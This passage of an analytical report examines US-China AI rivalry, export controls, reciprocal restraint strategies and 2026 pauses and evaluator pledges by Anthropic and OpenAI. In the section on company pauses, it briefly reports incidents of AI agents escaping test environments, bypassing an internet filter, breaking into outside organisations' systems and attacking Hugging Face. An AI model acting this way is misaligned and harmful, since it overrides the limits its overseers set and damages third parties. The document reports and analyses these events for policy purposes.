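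A more basic problem is that Washington can use export controls as leverage only if it demands something in return for easing them. Nixon had such a demand for Safeguard and NATO had one for its European missiles, but Washington has described no comparable trade for AI. The controls may still be slowing Chinese developers, and many officials would consider that reason enough to keep them, but keeping them for that reason is a different policy from trading them for Chinese restraint.

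Bessent's argument resembles that second policy. In September he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). At an event on 8 September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests he was answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he may have exaggerated for a domestic audience.

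We can't tell from his claim what Washington would do if China did pause, because a government that is certain its rival will build does best to build too, even if it would prefer that both hold back. His warning about losing is more informative. If he really believes that falling behind would be ruinous, the United States would need great confidence in Chinese restraint before it joined in, and only strong verification could provide that confidence. Washington has not publicly proposed a joint pause, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one.

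### The case for reassurance first

Supporters of restraint think that pressure confirms Chinese leaders' fear that the United States wants to keep their country permanently behind. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said in September that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He also said that China's hold on rare earths would stop the United States from using AI for evil. Gao does not speak for the government, but Bessent's warnings could easily strengthen this view. Each man says his own country must press on because of the other's ambitions.

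They also argue that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Trump made the same point when he said that the Chinese would make any chips they could not buy. This is partly right, because Chinese companies would often rather have bought Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them a reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. But Beijing began subsidising a national chip industry well before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had allowed them. Lifting controls now would probably not restore the old dependence, because Chinese buyers have learned that Washington can cut off supplies at short notice.

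Chinese scholars generally want Washington to move first. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization says the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it has introduced. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University was more guarded, telling Bloomberg that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next American curbs go further. An assessment published by Fudan University (2026) after the May summit, however, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

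Washington has not yet tried reassurance in Osgood's sense. The H200 decision loosened a control, but Trump did not present it as part of a policy of restraint. A president who wanted to exploit China might also have approved a profitable sale of second-tier chips. Beijing's failure to reciprocate is therefore weak evidence against the strategy. Lifting the rule on rented computing would be a more convincing sign of restraint, but if Washington later reversed the decision, China would keep any models it had already trained.

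A temporary promise not to add new controls would fit Osgood's plan better. Washington could announce it for six months and invite China to make a matching promise on minerals. China could easily check whether Washington was keeping its promise, and the United States would keep its existing controls and its lead. Garcia Herrero's comments suggest that Beijing would welcome this. As critics would object, China would use the six months to stockpile chips and improve its own, but it can already do some of that under the present rules.

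### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

If China is building AI mainly because it fears being left behind, the case for reassurance is stronger. Permanent controls are easier to justify if Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first whatever the United States does.

The Chinese government has published more about using AI than about superintelligence. The State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan focuses on spreading AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. The small number of H200 orders also supports Rendall and colleagues' doubts that China is racing, since a government trying to win within a few years would presumably want every powerful chip it could get.

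Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive spoke publicly of working towards superintelligence. Chinese open models also perform nearly as well as American ones at a fraction of the cost to users. On 8 September, American security agencies offered one explanation when they accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from American systems. They said the Chinese government may have known. Companies can learn from a rival's model this way without being able to overtake it, so the accusation is better evidence that they want to keep up than that they expect to win.

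The public evidence fits a Chinese government determined not to depend on the United States or fall permanently behind. It fits a sprint to superintelligence less well, although Beijing could be hiding a project or could decide to start one. China's preferences might then match an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and in both it would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. American officials who treat Chinese intentions as settled have little public evidence for doing so. But China may be cautious only because it is behind in chips, and it could become more ambitious once it catches up.

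### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on 19 November, he reported a more specific understanding that humans should always take part in military AI's decisions.

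Bessent first said the military agreement meant that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a ship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Xi's published remarks are broader. According to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times, he said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

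Even in its narrow form, the agreement has some value because it gives officials on both sides a principle to cite against colleagues who want to hand over more decisions to machines. It extends an understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government was likely to want a computer to start a war without human approval, so each gave up little and learned little about the other's intentions.

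Trump went further on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". He gave no details. He had rejected global regulation of AI the day before, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants a bilateral arrangement, but he has not said whether the guardrails would limit what either country builds.

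The November rule is unlikely to have produced the pledge, though supporters of pressure might credit it because it took effect on the day of the meeting. The leaders had agreed to AI talks in May and to the incident channel in September, Xi was already calling for human control, and Bessent had put human judgment on the agenda six days before Washington filed the rule. No official account from either side links the rule to the pledge.

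Restraint is a slightly more plausible explanation for the AI agreements than bargaining chips, because the talks took place during a truce in which both sides had suspended some of their measures. But each government accepted the truce only after discovering how much damage the other could do, and China's leverage over minerals contributed to the truce at least as much as America's leverage over chips. A simpler explanation for the agreements is that both governments saw a shared danger and could act on it without giving up any part of the AI race.

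### What remains for Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but the preparations have not gone smoothly. In early December, American agencies warned companies that new Chinese regulations could lead to the confiscation of their assets if they complied with US export controls. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Washington also complains that China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths.

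Trump could offer to soften or suspend the November rule in return for a Chinese commitment on AI, such as letting outside evaluators test China's most capable models. The timing would allow such a trade, since the truce expires on 10 January, the Commerce Department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February to obtain licences. However, officials have described the main business for Miami as tariffs and the future of the truce. Trump said in his opening remarks in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

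## Pauses and matched pledges among AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026, though neither Trump nor Xi has offered to slow his own country's AI developers. In September Anthropic also made a safety commitment, and OpenAI promised the same day to match it. A company thinking of stopping worries, much as a state does, that its rivals will carry on without it.

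### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that is level with its rivals would fall behind if it stopped alone. But if every company followed this rule, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest.

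In June Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises its proposal that well-resourced laboratories in different countries slow down or pause under the same conditions, with verification. Anthropic thought that one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish much less than several stopping together. It cited the INF Treaty to argue that rivals can verify such limits, though it admitted that this would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Five days after publishing the report, it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

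The release didn't break any promise, because nobody else had agreed to pause. But an offer to stop if everyone else does is weak evidence of a company's intentions, because companies with assurance preferences and companies with prisoner's dilemma preferences would both make it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, calls such an offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse.

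Anthropic did hold back a model on its own that spring. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This fits the new policy, since Anthropic had a lead to give up.

### Pauses after accidents

The pauses of late summer had a different cause. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI suspended frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), for two weeks the company stopped using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train models it was preparing to release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest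 planned run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic also had accidents, in which its Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests it had meant to seal off and got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

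On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use that let them operate tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

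OpenAI and Anthropic each paused just after losing control of their own agents, which was reason enough to stop whatever the other company did. Anthropic's August pause need not have been a reply to OpenAI's, despite the timing. Neither company seems to have presented its pause as a step for rivals to match. OpenAI came closest in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, where it asked for common measurements and incident reporting. These pauses are therefore poor tests of reciprocation, much like the 1991 cuts that each military already wanted to make.

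According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI later said that the September halt was a real competitive disadvantage and that a laboratory that slows down alone can't know whether others are doing the same.

### The pledge that OpenAI matched

The clearest test began on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He wanted to slow training enough for safety work to keep up, but not to halt it. He called this "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to an open letter of that name.

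Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company admits outside evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The evaluators would have continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

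Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, according to Altman, people at OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. Like Gorbachev in 1991, Altman may have responded quickly because he was already inclined to do what his rival asked.

The other companies promised less. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the newsletter writer Alberto. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary but noted that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg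 Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

On 29 September all five companies and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that wording while giving the auditor or evaluator much less than employee-like access.

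### What the evaluators got

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The choice was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought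 the removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable.
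- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

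Zvi welcomes the work but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and may talk only to certain people, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi judges that Anthropic hasn't provided fully employee-like access either, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. Still, Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to the original pledge.

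OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. In either case, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, even if the contracts allow them to say more.

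Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had accepted outside scrutiny before Amodei's essay. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could decide which confidential facts METR published. The September pledge promised a continuing presence and more freedom to publish. Google and Meta had accepted the earlier access before anyone publicly challenged them to match a rival, so their participation can't count as a response to Anthropic.

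### A second step, and no matching delay

On 30 November, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which would give the company time to improve security and alignment. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

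Anthropic will also voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and it may lengthen that wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research about 12% of the time. A 60- to 90-day wait would keep it out 50% to 75% of the time.

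A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree among themselves on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI had also promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Publishing these commercially sensitive figures is a real concession, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common yardstick. But outsiders can't verify the figures, and OpenAI's chief scientist had presented the idea eight days before Amodei's essay, so it wasn't a reply to him. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay.

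Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's critical commentary on Amodei's plan. The releases show that Anthropic risks falling behind competitors while it waits. They aren't evidence that Google refused to do the same, because all four came out before Amodei publicly described Anthropic's delay as an example for others.

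| Step in 2026 | Reason given | Offered for others to match? | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its own agents escaped | Apparently not | None needed |
| Anthropic pauses risky tests and training, August | Its own models reached outside systems | Apparently not | None needed |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, September | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | Yes | OpenAI promises the same, then offers narrower access |
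| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | An agent bypassed a filter | Not as a pause | No pause known to be a reply |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and adds a 14-day wait, announced November | Time for safety work, not an incident | Partly, through a proposed law | No matching delay by early December |

### How close was this to Osgood's plan?

Amodei followed several of Osgood's rules in September. He announced the whole plan, began with a step that gave up little of Anthropic's lead, and didn't make that step depend on a reply. Outsiders can also check the step, because METR can publish its findings. He departed from Osgood's rules by asking governments to make other companies match it, whereas Osgood wanted only to invite the other side to reciprocate. But a company may accept a regulator's demand more easily than a rival's, because obeying the law isn't giving in to a competitor.

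The November delay fits Osgood's strategy less well. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. In October, Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. This was hardly the advance announcement to rivals that Osgood called for. METR's researchers could in principle confirm both the delay and the 14-day wait, which would make the two steps much more convincing. They would still have to judge which research counts as safety work, because safety work is exempt from the wait.

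### Cheap pledges, market leaders and lost customers

Altman gave up nothing when he made his pledge. OpenAI only had to give something up when it decided which files to open, and by then the offer had shrunk. In Kydd's terms, a company with something to hide could accept a six-week review of its test methods, but it would be much less willing to admit evaluators who can publish what they like. The terms of access are therefore more informative than the promise. Even good access has limits. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the tests.

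Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its position. Holger Mueller, an industry analyst cited by Fudan University, asked whether the company hoped to freeze the competition or slow its rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, since an equal waiting period for everyone tends to keep the leader in front. Ojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That is good evidence that Amodei believes them, but his proposal could still favour Anthropic.

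The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic published its June report three days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, and Amodei's second essay came out eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% that morning, but index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. If investors reward caution, pauses will be easier for companies to keep up, but rivals will learn less from them, because a company that cared only about its share price would pause too.

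Customers have had little reason to leave so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November. The pretraining delay would not affect sales until 2027, when the next model would arrive late. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. If that happens, deciding whether to extend the delay will be a harder test of the company's restraint.

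### Companies have a government above them

Amodei concluded that only a law would ensure that every company complied. No higher authority can impose one on Washington and Beijing. Amodei also credits informal pressure with spreading good practice among companies. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Washington and Beijing lack this pressure too, since neither is likely to change its AI policy after losing a recruit to the other.

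Companies also have the advantage of sharing outside evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can learn how two rivals behave. No outside body has comparable access to both American and Chinese laboratories, and each government would worry that inspectors were spying.

Companies have a harder task than governments in some respects. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Two governments can reach an agreement without that obstacle, and they can use satellites and intelligence agencies to look for cheating, which companies can't.

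On balance, the companies' failure to keep a matched pledge would be stronger evidence about states than their success. If OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep one even with shared evaluators and a common government, the United States and China will probably find it harder. If the companies do keep it, the reason may be the threat of regulation, which states would not face.

A slowdown by American companies may not reassure China, whose leaders could reasonably wonder whether the companies are only trying to slow everyone else. Amodei wants Washington to seek cooperation with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development.
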